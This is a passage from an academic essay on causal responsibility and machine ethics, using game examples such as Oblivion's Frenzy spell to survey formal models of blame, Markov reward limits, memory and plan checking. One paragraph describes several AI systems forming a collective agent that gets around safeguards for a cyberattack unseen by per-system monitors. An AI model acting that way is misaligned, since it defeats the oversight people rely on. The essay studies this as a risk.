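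In the settlement case, the ghoul leader's decision closely fits Hart and Honoré's description. The leader acts freely, knows what he is doing, exploits a situation the negotiator created, and is not working with the negotiator. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno seem to mean something similar when they write that the slaughter goes beyond the player's involvement in the conflict. On this account, the honest negotiator is not to blame for the massacre even if it was foreseeable.

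The malicious negotiator is harder to classify. The article discusses a nephew who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping the ship will sink, and it does. It denies that the nephew caused the death, because nobody could realistically see the suggestion as part of a project to kill. A negotiator who knows nothing about the ghoul leader and merely hopes for violence resembles the nephew, although his agreement does open the door. A negotiator who picked this leader for his temper is closer to the man in *Field*.

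Judgements of degree are hard to predict. In another English case, *Wallace*, a woman attacked a man with acid. Many months later, in constant pain, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. The article considers this the clearest possible case of an unbroken link. The judge had to ask the jury whether suicide was a reasonably foreseeable result of the attack, and the jury did not convict her of murder. Critics complain that Hart and Honoré's conditions are too vague to settle disputed cases, and Feinberg's scale is vaguer still. The designers of a program that used the scale would have to choose a threshold.

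### Harm that nobody planned

In the cases so far, at least one person has seen the whole chain. Now suppose that three players act without knowing about each other. One props open the gate of the ghouls' den to air a tunnel, another leaves meat there for a stray dog, and a third chases some creatures off a nearby road. The creatures smell the meat, go in through the gate and kill the ghouls.

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) calls this a distributed moral action: a good or evil result of interactions that are each morally neutral. He argues that we will overlook such actions if our ethics centres on intention. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. If we look for the person who intended *C*, we find nobody, and nobody is held responsible for a problem that affects everybody.

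Floridi proposes to start from the harm to the patient and work back, borrowing an idea from the training of neural networks, where a program sends an error at the output back through the network to adjust every connection. The procedure is:

1. Identify the distributed action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended.
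4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The default resembles strict liability, under which the keeper of an animal must pay for the damage it does even if the keeper was not careless. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved. The rule is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish, so everyone has to know about it in advance. If the agents know that they will all answer for the result, they have a reason to restrain themselves and one another.

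Two Dutch Supreme Court rulings illustrate the idea. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side. When a third joined them, the court held in 1948 that all three were fully responsible. On one river, up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up alongside them, the court held in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible. Any of the cyclists could easily have corrected the situation, but it was much harder for the three boats already there.

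An objection to Floridi's rule is that it is unfair to people who could not have known or done anything. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) set stricter conditions. A person is responsible for an outcome only if their conduct was an autonomous choice, it causally contributed to the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They also warn against holding people responsible for what a group did merely because they belong to it, since praise and blame might then fall on everyone indiscriminately. Floridi's rule avoids that danger by requiring each agent to have contributed causally, but it does not require that they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

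Floridi concedes that some responsibility is tragic and unfair, but replies that in other cases announcing in advance that agents will answer for the whole makes up for the missing intention. The announcement works for the cyclists, who can see one another. It does little for the player who left meat for a dog, because that player cannot see the whole. The Dutch rulings also fit Braham and van Hees's conditions at least as well as Floridi's default, since the cyclists and the boats differed in how easily each could have put things right. Floridi allows for this by suggesting that responsibility might vary with an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. He also admits that his rule could make people too cautious to act at all.

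### Dividing blame by calculation

A formula can divide blame more finely than an all-or-nothing rule, but the result depends on what the formula measures. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their formula for degree of blameworthiness to a group of fishermen who all overfish. If more than a couple of them do so, the stocks will collapse and nobody will be allowed to fish the following year.

Suppose there are ten fishermen and the stocks collapse if more than two overfish. One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly two of the other nine overfish. If he thinks that each of them will do so with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then, leaving costs aside, his degree of blameworthiness is

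δ = 36 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)⁷

where 36 is the number of ways to pick two fishermen out of nine.

| Chance that each of the others overfishes | Blameworthiness of one fisherman | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |

Treated as a single agent, the group could have saved the stocks by fishing less, so its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1 in every row. The individual fishermen's degrees need not add up to that. In the last row they add up to only a small fraction of it, because each fisherman is nearly certain that the others will ruin the fishery anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it disconcerting that each might get much less than an equal share of the blame. They suggest that an earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern could help divide the group's blame, but leave the details to further research.

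Chockler and Halpern's measure does not depend on agents' beliefs. It is based on the smallest set of acts that would have had to be different to avoid the outcome, and each agent's score is the fraction of those acts that were its own. Eight of the ten fishermen would have had to hold back, so each gets 1/8. Each of the three players who accidentally killed the ghouls gets 1, because changing any one of their acts would have prevented the deaths. For the players, the measure gives the same result as Floridi's default, although their blameworthiness is close to 0 because none of them could have expected the deaths.

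Both calculations treat the agents as choosing once. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) deals with agents who take turns, see only part of the situation, and respond to one another. In one of its examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's act is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

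Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition starts with a smallest set of acts that would have had to change to prevent the outcome. This excludes the bodyguard's act, because changing the assassin's act alone would have saved the victim. An act in the set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the altered story. Otherwise it is only a background condition, which they call a contingency.

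The distinction matters for an agent with a backup plan. Suppose an assassin poisons the water, but would have made an attempt later if he had not done so. Saving the victim would have required changing what the assassin did on both occasions. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, this assassin's responsibility is 1/2, while an assassin with no backup plan has a responsibility of 1. A player who had a second pack of creatures ready in case the first never reached the den would also have a responsibility of 1/2.

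To remove it, Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count an agent's own contingencies against the total. They also average over all the ways in which the outcome could have been avoided:

responsibility = Σ *b* × (*m* / *k*) / Σ *b*

For each way of avoiding the outcome, *m* is the number of the agent's own acts in the cause, *k* is the number of acts that would have to change (not counting the agent's own contingencies), and *b* is a weight the designer chooses. Both assassins now get 1.

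The researchers tested the definitions on 250 games of a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes, with hands of four to eight cards. The task was to explain why one team had failed to win. With six cards each, the two teammates made 12 moves between them. In at least half of these games, the Halpern-Pearl definition misclassified two or more contingencies as causes, and the but-for test misclassified three or more. The largest total change in the two teammates' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors in any one game was 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers set the weights.

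The choice of weights mattered even without any errors. In one five-card game that ended in a draw, the team could have won in 19 ways. As the researchers took more detail into account, most of the responsibility shifted from one teammate to the other. The definition may therefore identify the causes correctly but still leave open how to share responsibility for them.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also assumed that they knew each player's strategy and every chance event, and they searched all the alternatives. A game engine could do this for characters it controls, but it would have to guess what human players would have done in situations that never arose.

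### When a group is an agent itself

Giving the fishermen's group a blameworthiness close to 1 assumes that the group could have made a decision. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that it makes sense to treat a group as an agent if we can predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. Formally, a simple causal model with one agent must faithfully represent the detailed model with several.

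Their example is a common two-part design for learning programs. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward that each action will bring. Neither part aims directly at the reward, yet the whole system behaves as if it did. The test would count anything as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well, so Jørgensen and colleagues also require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour in at least some circumstances.

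The ten fishermen would probably fail this test, because we can predict what they do by assuming that each wants a bigger catch, but not by assuming that the group wants to keep fishing next year. The figure of 1 describes what they could have achieved together, but they made no group decision that could be blamed. If they had voted on quotas and kept to them, the group might pass. Jørgensen and colleagues use their framework to measure how far different voting methods turn voters into one agent.

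They are mainly concerned about AI. Several simple systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has, or combine harmless individual abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. A monitor that examined each system separately would find no harmful goal. The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a similar worry about human organisations. If a group can be responsible when none of its members is, the members have an incentive to arrange their work so that none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees think Pettit reached his conclusion too quickly, without the formal analysis needed to trace each member's part.

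### Working for someone with a hidden aim

An AI system can also be the intermediary. Suppose a person asks it to do a series of harmless-looking tasks and hides their purpose. Like the deceived raiders, the system lacks full knowledge, so its work does not break the link between the person and the harm. This holds whether or not it makes sense to blame a machine for anything.

Whether the system also bears some responsibility depends on what it could have known. Let *h* be the probability that the work will lead to harm if the system helps, given everything the system could see. Let *r* be the probability that refusing would prevent that harm. Leaving costs aside, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives δ = *h* × *r*.

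| What the system could see | *h* | *r* | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task on its own | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0009 |
| The whole series of tasks | 40% | 90% | 0.36 |
| The whole series, when other systems would do the work | 40% | 5% | 0.02 |

The first two rows differ only in how much of the history the system had. If it had no access to earlier conversations, it could not have linked the tasks. Its operator might have been able to, in which case the question is what the operator should have known. But linking users' requests across conversations would mean keeping and searching the records of many people who have done nothing wrong.

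The last row repeats the fishermen's problem. One system's refusal has little effect if others will help anyway, but if every system helps for that reason, the person gets the help. Judging the systems as a group removes this excuse, but only if they or their operators can act together.

A person could also spread the tasks over several companies' systems, so that none of them has the view in the second row. Under Floridi's rule, all the companies would be responsible by default. That would give them a reason to share warnings, but also to refuse a lot of innocent work, because a single task looks the same whoever asks for it.

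The law has another way to assign responsibility when the agent in the middle cannot be held responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can be liable because they bear the risk of what someone or something else does, as employers do for their employees and owners do for dangerous dogs. A company that deploys an AI system could likewise bear the risk of its work. The company would then have to pay for some harms that neither it nor the system could have foreseen, while the person with the hidden aim would still be fully to blame.

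## What must the machine represent about its world?

A villager attacks the player, and the player kills them. In one history, the villager attacked unprovoked. In another, the player had cast the Frenzy spell on them a minute earlier. Suppose a morality system describes the villager in both histories as "alive, nearby and attacking". It will then judge the two killings alike, whatever its moral rules are. If *s*(*h*) is the system's description of the situation after a history *h*, and *f* is any rule that turns descriptions into verdicts, then

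*s*(*h*₁) = *s*(*h*₂) implies *f*(*s*(*h*₁)) = *f*(*s*(*h*₂))

The designers have to change the description, because a better rule cannot help here. Computer scientists call a description of the present a Markov state if it contains everything the next judgement or decision requires, so that the system can ignore the past. "Alive, nearby and attacking" is not a Markov state for judging self-defence, because it leaves out information that the judgement requires.

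The machine's description of the world must include provenance, a record of which act, by which agent, caused a present condition. If the description contains only "enraged," a rule can't distinguish a player who enraged a villager with a spell and then killed him while fighting back from a player who did the same to a villager enraged by a rival wizard. The second player has done nothing wrong. With "enraged by the player's spell" in the state, a rule can treat the two killings differently without looking at the past again.

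### Rewards that ignore the past

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the reward being a number it receives after each step. In the standard set-up, called Markov reward, this number depends only on the present state, the act and perhaps the state that follows. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed this way. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward makes all four ways of doing this better than every other way of moving.

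A version of another of their examples shows why. A robot passes through two rooms and presses either the left or the right button in each. Its task is to press left once and right once, so left-right and right-left are both acceptable. Suppose both earn the highest possible total, *T*. Together they earn 2*T*, the sum of four rewards, one for each button in each room. Left-left and right-right together use the same four rewards, so they also earn 2*T*. Since neither can earn more than *T*, each earns exactly *T*. The robot therefore has no reason to avoid pressing the same button twice.

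The spell case has a similar structure. Let *w*(cast) be the value of casting the spell on a peaceful villager, and *w*(kill) the value of killing a villager who is attacking. For simplicity, suppose the spell does no harm if the player then runs away and nobody gets hurt.

| History | Verdict we want | What the system computes |
|---|---|---|
| A rival enrages the villager, and the player kills in self-defence | 0 | *w*(kill) |
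| The player casts the spell, then runs away | 0 | *w*(cast) |
| The player casts the spell, then kills the villager | −20 | *w*(cast) + *w*(kill) |

The first two rows require both values to be 0, so the third total is also 0. The designer could set *w*(cast) to −20, but the player who ran away would then get the same penalty as the killer.

Abel and colleagues' theorem shows only that such tasks exist. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the theorem rests on counterexamples and does not give general conditions for when a task is expressible. But when Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three possible acts, they found some inexpressible tasks under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. A designer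 could use it to check whether a state description is good enough for a particular norm.

Rewarding whole histories would avoid the problem, but such rewards would be very hard for a program to learn. With ten possible acts at each step, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 acts, so the program would hardly ever encounter the same one twice.

### Adding memory to the state

A more practical remedy is to add only the relevant part of the past to the state. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for fairness. Suppose an agency has 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. It can send country A 20,000 a month for two months and then do the same for country B, or it can send each country 10,000 a month for four months. The first plan makes country B wait, but someone who looked only at the final totals could not tell the plans apart, because each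 country gets 40,000 doses either way.

Their remedy has three parts: a finite set of memory states, a starting memory, and a rule that updates the memory after each step, using the old memory, the act and the new state of the world. For one villager in Oblivion, the memory could be:

- "not enraged" at the start;
- "enraged by the player" after the player casts the spell;
- "enraged by someone else" after anyone else casts it;
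- "not enraged" again when the spell wears off.

When the program's state includes memory, the penalty for killing an attacking villager can depend on what that memory currently holds, and the program can learn using ordinary methods. Researchers have added memory to states in this way since at least the 1990s. One form is the reward machine, a small automaton that changes state as events happen and whose current state helps determine the reward.

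Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory is enough to track how well each person has fared exactly when the measure has a finite number of possible values and, for each value, a finite-state machine can recognise the histories that lead to it. Whether the player has enraged a particular villager meets both conditions. Whether the player has saved more villagers than they have killed also has only two possible values, but it fails the second condition because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. In practice games end, so a large enough counter is sufficient.

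Besides storing the memory, the program must learn how to act in each memory state. Alamdari and colleagues speed this up by having the program work out, after every real step, what would have followed if its memory had been different. For example, after fighting a villager whom a rival had enraged with a spell, the program could also learn what penalty the same fight would have brought if it had cast the spell itself. In a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers, a program using this method did better on a measure that favours even shares than one that stored the same counts but learned only from what had actually happened.

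A machine can also limit its memory by letting old events fade. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) shows that this keeps the memory bounded however long the process runs. Suppose a program multiplies its tally of favours by 0.9 every day and adds at most one new favour. The tally can never exceed 10, and a favour from 30 days ago counts for about 0.04. This may be reasonable for sharing doughnuts, since people care more about who went without recently. But fading would be a poor way to store provenance. If a villager is still enraged after a month, the player who cast the spell is as much the source of the danger as on the first day, and a schemer could get around a fading memory by waiting.

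### What each judgement needs

Provenance is one of several things that a morality system has to represent. Different judgements about the same killing require different information.

| Question | What the machine must represent | In the spell case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the act help cause the harm? | Preconditions and effects of acts, and their order | The spell enrages, and enraged villagers attack |
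| How much blame does the agent deserve? | What the agent believed, or should have believed, at each step | Whether the player knew what the spell did |
| Did the agent intend the outcome? | The agent's alternatives, and how much it valued each result | Killing the villager outright would have brought a penalty |
| Was there a harm, and to whom? | Patients and their interests | The villager has an interest in staying alive |
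| Was the act justified? | Provenance of the condition that justifies it | The villager was hostile because of the player's spell |

A provenance entry works best if it refers to an act, not just to an agent. Suppose the player pays a wizard to enrage the villager. The program can trace the rage back to the payment, using the backward search described earlier, only if the entry refers to the wizard's casting of the spell and not just to the wizard. The entry should also have room for several acts, because two people may both be keeping the villager enraged. And it should distinguish "unknown" from "nobody". The trick works in Oblivion because the game in effect treats "nobody" as the cause whenever a villager is hostile.

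A program could keep the whole history instead of labelling conditions, and work out their provenance when needed, as the situation calculus allows. Labels are quicker to check, but they help only with questions the designer expected. A game that labelled only rage could solve the spell case but would have no record of who led the creatures into the ghouls' den.

Better records cannot settle which entities count as moral patients. Ultima IV, one of the games that Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno studied, treats a deer as one. Fighting the deer lowers the player's compassion score, as fighting a peaceful citizen does, and letting it escape raises the score. The program can do this because it labels every creature as evil or not evil, but that label does not describe what is good or bad for a deer. To judge an unfamiliar harm, such as fencing off the deer's water, a machine would also need to represent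 the animal's interests.

### Who knows what caused the harm?

A game engine has nearly complete information, but the game's characters do not, and neither does a robot on a real street. Khan and Soutchanski used their hacked-car example to define what it means for an agent to know the causes of an event. The car turns at J, a hacker corrupts its collision-avoidance system, and the car is damaged after turning at K. The agent may see all of this without knowing whether the system was already corrupted at the start.

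| | System intact at the start | System already corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| What damaged the car | The turn at K | The turn at J |
| Causal chain | Drive to J, hack, drive to K, turn at K | Drive to J, turn at J |
| Did the hack contribute? | Yes | No |

On their definition, an agent knows the causes of an event only if the causal chain is the same in every situation the agent considers possible. Here two chains are possible, so the agent knows that the car is damaged but not why, and does not know whether the hacker is responsible. A mechanic who had tested the system that morning would know, as would anyone who checked the car for damage after the first turn. Two observers can therefore see the same events and differ in what they know about the causes. Khan and Soutchanski also mention a secret ballot in which one voter casts the deciding vote and the others cannot find out who it was.

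If a morality system lacks information, it should be able to mark the agent who caused the harm as unknown. It must also represent what other agents knew. Suppose that a guard arrives after the player has cast the spell, sees a villager attacking people and kills the villager to protect them. The fact that the spell caused the villager's rage counts against the player but not against the guard, who had no way of knowing about it. A system that judged everyone by the engine's full record would treat the guard unfairly.

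Acts that nobody notices are harder to handle. Khan and Soutchanski assume that every agent learns of every act as it happens, so agents can be uncertain only about how things were at the start and what the acts have changed since. If a hidden rival cast the spell, a program built on this assumption would have no record of it. The program could then attribute the villager's rage only to something that was true from the beginning, such as a violent temper, and would wrongly blame the villager.

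To avoid this, an agent needs beliefs that can be false and a way to revise them. It could then consider several possible histories, including some with acts it did not see. Khan and Soutchanski left this extension to later work because revising beliefs complicates the logic. Researchers have since extended the approach in other directions, and according to Khan and colleagues it now covers acts with uncertain results, agents that act at the same time, and explanations of why an agent behaved as it did.

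### Would a capable agent have such a model anyway?

Writing down the preconditions and effects of every act is a lot of work, so designers might hope that a capable machine will learn them. Several theorems support this hope, within limits, by showing that an agent that performs well enough across enough tasks must have learned a world model. In these theorems, a world model is one that predicts how the world responds to changes or to the agent's acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators.

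Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. In one of their examples, a doctor who assesses patients' risks moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. To do well there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt proved that in almost all environments, an agent that can adapt to every change of a certain broad kind must have learned an approximate causal model, and that the approximation becomes exact as its decisions approach the best possible. They assume that:

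- the best decision depends on how the environment works;
- the agent does well after changes to any variable in the environment, including changes that happen only with some probability;
- the agent's decision does not itself alter the parts of the environment that determine how well it does.

The last assumption fits a doctor who only makes predictions. It excludes the spell and luring cases, where the player's act changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result could be extended to such cases.

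Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that do change their environment. Their agent can pursue goals of up to *n* sequential steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They showed how to extract a world model from the agent by making it choose between goals. Suppose we want to know what the agent has learned about how often the Frenzy spell provokes an attack. We have it cast the spell ten times and let it choose between two goals: provoking at most *k* attacks, or provoking more than *k*. If the true probability is 80%, a competent agent picks "more than *k*" when *k* is 7 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 8. We can estimate the probability from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

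If *P* is the true probability that an act leads to a certain result, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent with *P* = 0.5, this is 0.1 when *n* is 51 and 0.01 when *n* is 5,001. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore know a great deal about the effects of its acts, even if nobody designed it to have a model. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next act need not have learned any of these probabilities.

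The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can see the whole state and does not choose at random, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out irreversible events, so the theorem does not directly apply to killing villagers if their deaths are permanent.

The model may also omit rare events. If a peace agreement has a 1% chance of leading to a massacre, the error bound for a perfect agent with *n* = 51 is about 2 percentage points, so the bound allows a model in which massacres never happen.

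Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they see only in part. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) required good performance only on average and showed that an agent with a partial view needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs. These assumptions are closer to real conditions. Richens and colleagues had already recovered fairly accurate models in experiments with agents that failed completely at some of their goals.

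These results suggest that a capable agent will have much of what the first row of the table requires, but it may have little of the rest. One reason is that a world model predicts the future, and the future may not depend on how the present came about. If an enraged villager behaves the same way whoever cast the spell, an agent can predict and plan perfectly without remembering who cast it. Even Nayebi's theorem about memory requires an agent to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different expectations about what will happen next. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

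This would change if others kept track of who caused what. Suppose that guards punish whoever enraged the villager. The two histories would then lead to different outcomes, and a capable agent in that town would have to remember which one had occurred. But the agent might learn only what gets punished. If the guards missed every spell cast at night, it would do equally well with a model in which casting at night does not matter.

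The same reasoning applies to moral categories. The model in Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the variables that affect the agent's own measure of success, so the agent can perform perfectly without representing a villager's suffering if that suffering doesn't affect the measure. The model in the 2025 theorem covers every state, but only in the terms used to describe the states, so it can predict that a villager will die without representing that anyone has wronged them.

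A world model also doesn't settle every question about causes. Suppose that villagers attack half of the time, whether or not anyone casts a spell on them. The spell may do nothing, or it may enrage calm villagers and calm equal numbers of angry ones. An agent needs the same predictions in both cases. But if a particular villager attacked after the spell, we may want to know whether they would have attacked without it. They would have if the spell does nothing, but not if it reverses moods. Nayebi proved that even perfect knowledge of how likely each act's outcomes are does not generally answer such questions. It does answer them if acts have fixed effects, as they may in a simple game. Otherwise the machine needs further assumptions about how chance works.

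A designer could still use what the agent has learned. Richens and Everitt note that formal definitions of intention and harm depend on causal models, which are hard to build by hand, and that a sufficiently capable agent could supply them. The designer would then have to add moral patients, provenance and a record of the past to these models. Their theorems also show only that an agent's behaviour contains the causal information, not that the agent uses it when it plans.

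### What a fuller record costs

A machine can answer more questions if it represents more detail, but it doesn't have to store everything it might be asked about. In the reactor example from Khan and colleagues, the temperature changes continuously. An older version of their logic gave such quantities values only when somebody acted, so a program could not determine the core's temperature between acts. The newer version stores the temperature at the latest act and how fast it is changing, then calculates the temperature at any time until the next act. A game could handle poison in the same way by recording who gave it, when, and how quickly it works. So far, the method covers only conditions on a single quantity. It finds the act that started the decisive change, such as the poisoning, but not the earlier acts that made that act possible, such as the theft of the poison.

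A game that recorded ten of a single player's acts a second, at 100 bytes each, would write only 3.6 megabytes an hour, but learning from that record is much harder. If each of 200 villagers has one of four provenance labels, the labels take up only 400 bits but have 4²⁰⁰ possible combinations, or more than 10¹²⁰, which is too many for any program to learn separately what to do in each. The program has to treat most labels as irrelevant to most decisions and apply what it learns about one villager to others. These simplifications can hide a link between acts that the designer did not expect.

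Outside games, the machine's record is about real people. A household robot that could work out who provoked a quarrel would have to remember what everyone in the family had said and done, including many things that turned out not to matter. Keeping only labels for conditions that might later excuse a harm would be less intrusive, but the robot would still have to watch everything to decide what to label. Deleting the rest could also destroy evidence that would expose a schemer or clear someone who looks guilty. If there is any limit on how long the machine keeps its records, a patient schemer could wait until the records of earlier acts are deleted.

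An AI assistant that starts every conversation afresh cannot link requests that someone spreads over several conversations. A short summary of earlier conversations would help only if it kept the details needed to link the requests. The summary is a memory in Alamdari and colleagues' sense, and the rule that updates it determines which histories the assistant can tell apart. A summary written to make the assistant more convenient might record that someone likes chemistry and prefers brief answers, but omit the questions that would have revealed a plan.

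## Can a machine check a whole plan before acting on it?

An artificial moral agent that plans several steps ahead can check the whole plan before taking the first step, and connect the spell to the killing before anyone gets hurt. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) showed how to do this for several ethical principles. They point out that judging each act in isolation can also be too strict, because a step that makes things worse for a while may be necessary for a much better result.

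### Leaving out parts of the plan

The method uses a standard kind of planning program. The designer describes the world as a set of facts and lists the acts available to the agent, with their preconditions and effects. The designer also specifies which facts hold at the start, which facts the agent's goal requires at the end, and which events happen by themselves at fixed times, such as a trolley rolling along a track. The designer then gives every act and every fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad. The value of a state is the sum of the numbers for the facts that hold in it.

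| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| No bad acts (deontology) | No act in it has a negative value | Polynomial time |
| Best outcome (utilitarianism) | No reachable state is better than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Every bad fact in the final state would still hold whichever acts the agent left out | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's rule | No other plan would avoid any of the bad facts in its final state | PSPACE-complete |
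| No harm as a means | No bad fact in the final state is a means to any part of the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It has no bad acts, part of the goal is good and no part is bad, no harm is a means, and the final state has a positive value | co-NP-complete |

Berreby and colleagues find causes by matching effects to preconditions, whereas Lindner and colleagues ask what would happen if the plan were different. Their program tests whether a plan caused a harm by removing some of the acts and running the rest, skipping any that are no longer possible. If the harm disappears, the plan caused it. The program tests whether the harm was a means to the goal by keeping the acts but deleting the harmful effect from some of them. If part of the goal then fails, the harm was a means.

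The program has to try every combination of deletions. Suppose a lamp and a candle both light a room, which makes an object visible. Deleting the light from either one leaves the object visible, so the program must delete both to discover that the light was a means. But if an agent presses a switch twice, deleting both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, so the program must delete only one to see a difference.

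A plan with *n* acts has 2ⁿ such combinations. One combination that avoids the harm is enough to reject a plan, but no known method can always confirm that a plan is permissible without an exponentially growing search. This is roughly what "co-NP-complete" means. The PSPACE-complete checks are probably harder, because the program must consider every other plan the agent could have followed.

### Two trolley plans

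Lindner and colleagues illustrate the principles with two versions of the trolley problem. In both, the five people are worth 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one man is worth 1 or −1. Pulling the lever to divert the trolley has a value of 0, while pushing the man off a footbridge to stop it has a value of −1. Either act leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth −5 + 1 = −4.

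| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| No bad acts | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Best outcome | Allowed | Allowed |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asimov's rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No harm as a means | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Allowed | Forbidden |

If we delete the man's death from the lever plan, the trolley still turns onto the side track and the five survive, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge model, a single fact represents the man lying dead on the track. If we delete that fact, he is still on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means. Asimov's rule leaves the agent with no permissible option, because it also forbids doing nothing when another plan would have saved the five.

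The footbridge verdict depends on how the designer models the case, as does the loop verdict under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. If "on the track" and "dead" were separate facts in the model, the man's death would not count as a means. The double-effect principle would then forbid the push only because the designer had given pushing a negative value.

### The spell plan

To apply the principles to the spell case, suppose that each person is worth 10 alive and −10 dead, a tested spell is worth 1, killing a peaceful villager is worth −20, and everything else is worth 0. An enraged villager whom nobody stops will kill the player. The table compares three plans:

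- The player casts the spell and kills the villager in self-defence, with the stated goal "the villager is dead and I have no penalty".
- The player does the same, with the stated goal "I have tested the spell".
- A rival has enraged the villager. The player, who does not know the spell and cannot escape, kills the villager to survive.

| Principle | Spell trick, true goal stated | Spell trick, false goal stated | Genuine self-defence |
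|---|---|---|---|
| No bad acts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Best outcome | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asimov's rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No harm as a means | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

The rule against bad acts fails in the same way as Oblivion. It forbids killing a peaceful villager, but the plan is to cast the spell and then kill an attacker, and neither act is on the rule's list. As with Markov reward, adding either act to the list would also make innocent players count as guilty.

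The best-outcome principle gives the right answer in all three columns. The trick leads to a state worth 10 − 10 + 1 = 1, while doing nothing leads to one worth 20. In the genuine case, one person dies whatever the player does, so killing the attacker is as good as any other option. But the principle would also forbid a player from fighting off two enraged villagers, or from buying a loaf of bread if giving the money away would do more good.

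The do-no-harm principle forbids the trick because leaving out the killing would save the villager. It does not link the spell to the killing, and it forbids genuine self-defence for the same reason. A designer could improve the result by replacing "dead" in the list of harms with "killed while peaceful" and "killed while enraged by the player's spell". The principle would then forbid the trick and allow genuine self-defence, provided that the model records who enraged the villager.

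The last two principles depend on the stated goal. If the goal is to test the spell, the player achieves it whether or not the villager dies, so the death counts as a side effect. The double-effect principle also requires the final state to have a positive value, and it does, because the player's survival contributes 10, even though the player was already safe before casting the spell. Lindner and colleagues intend this condition to weigh the effects of the plan, but their formula adds up every fact in the final state, including those the plan did not change. In a town with a hundred living villagers, the total would stay positive even if the player murdered several of them. Comparing the final state with the result of doing nothing would fix this.

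### Automating the doctrine of double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, built a logical language that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Under their version of the doctrine, an agent may perform an act if:

1. no rule forbids it;
2. its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount, γ;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
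4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the act.

They implemented the first four but left the fifth for later because it concerns what the agent would want if things were different, which is hard to compute.

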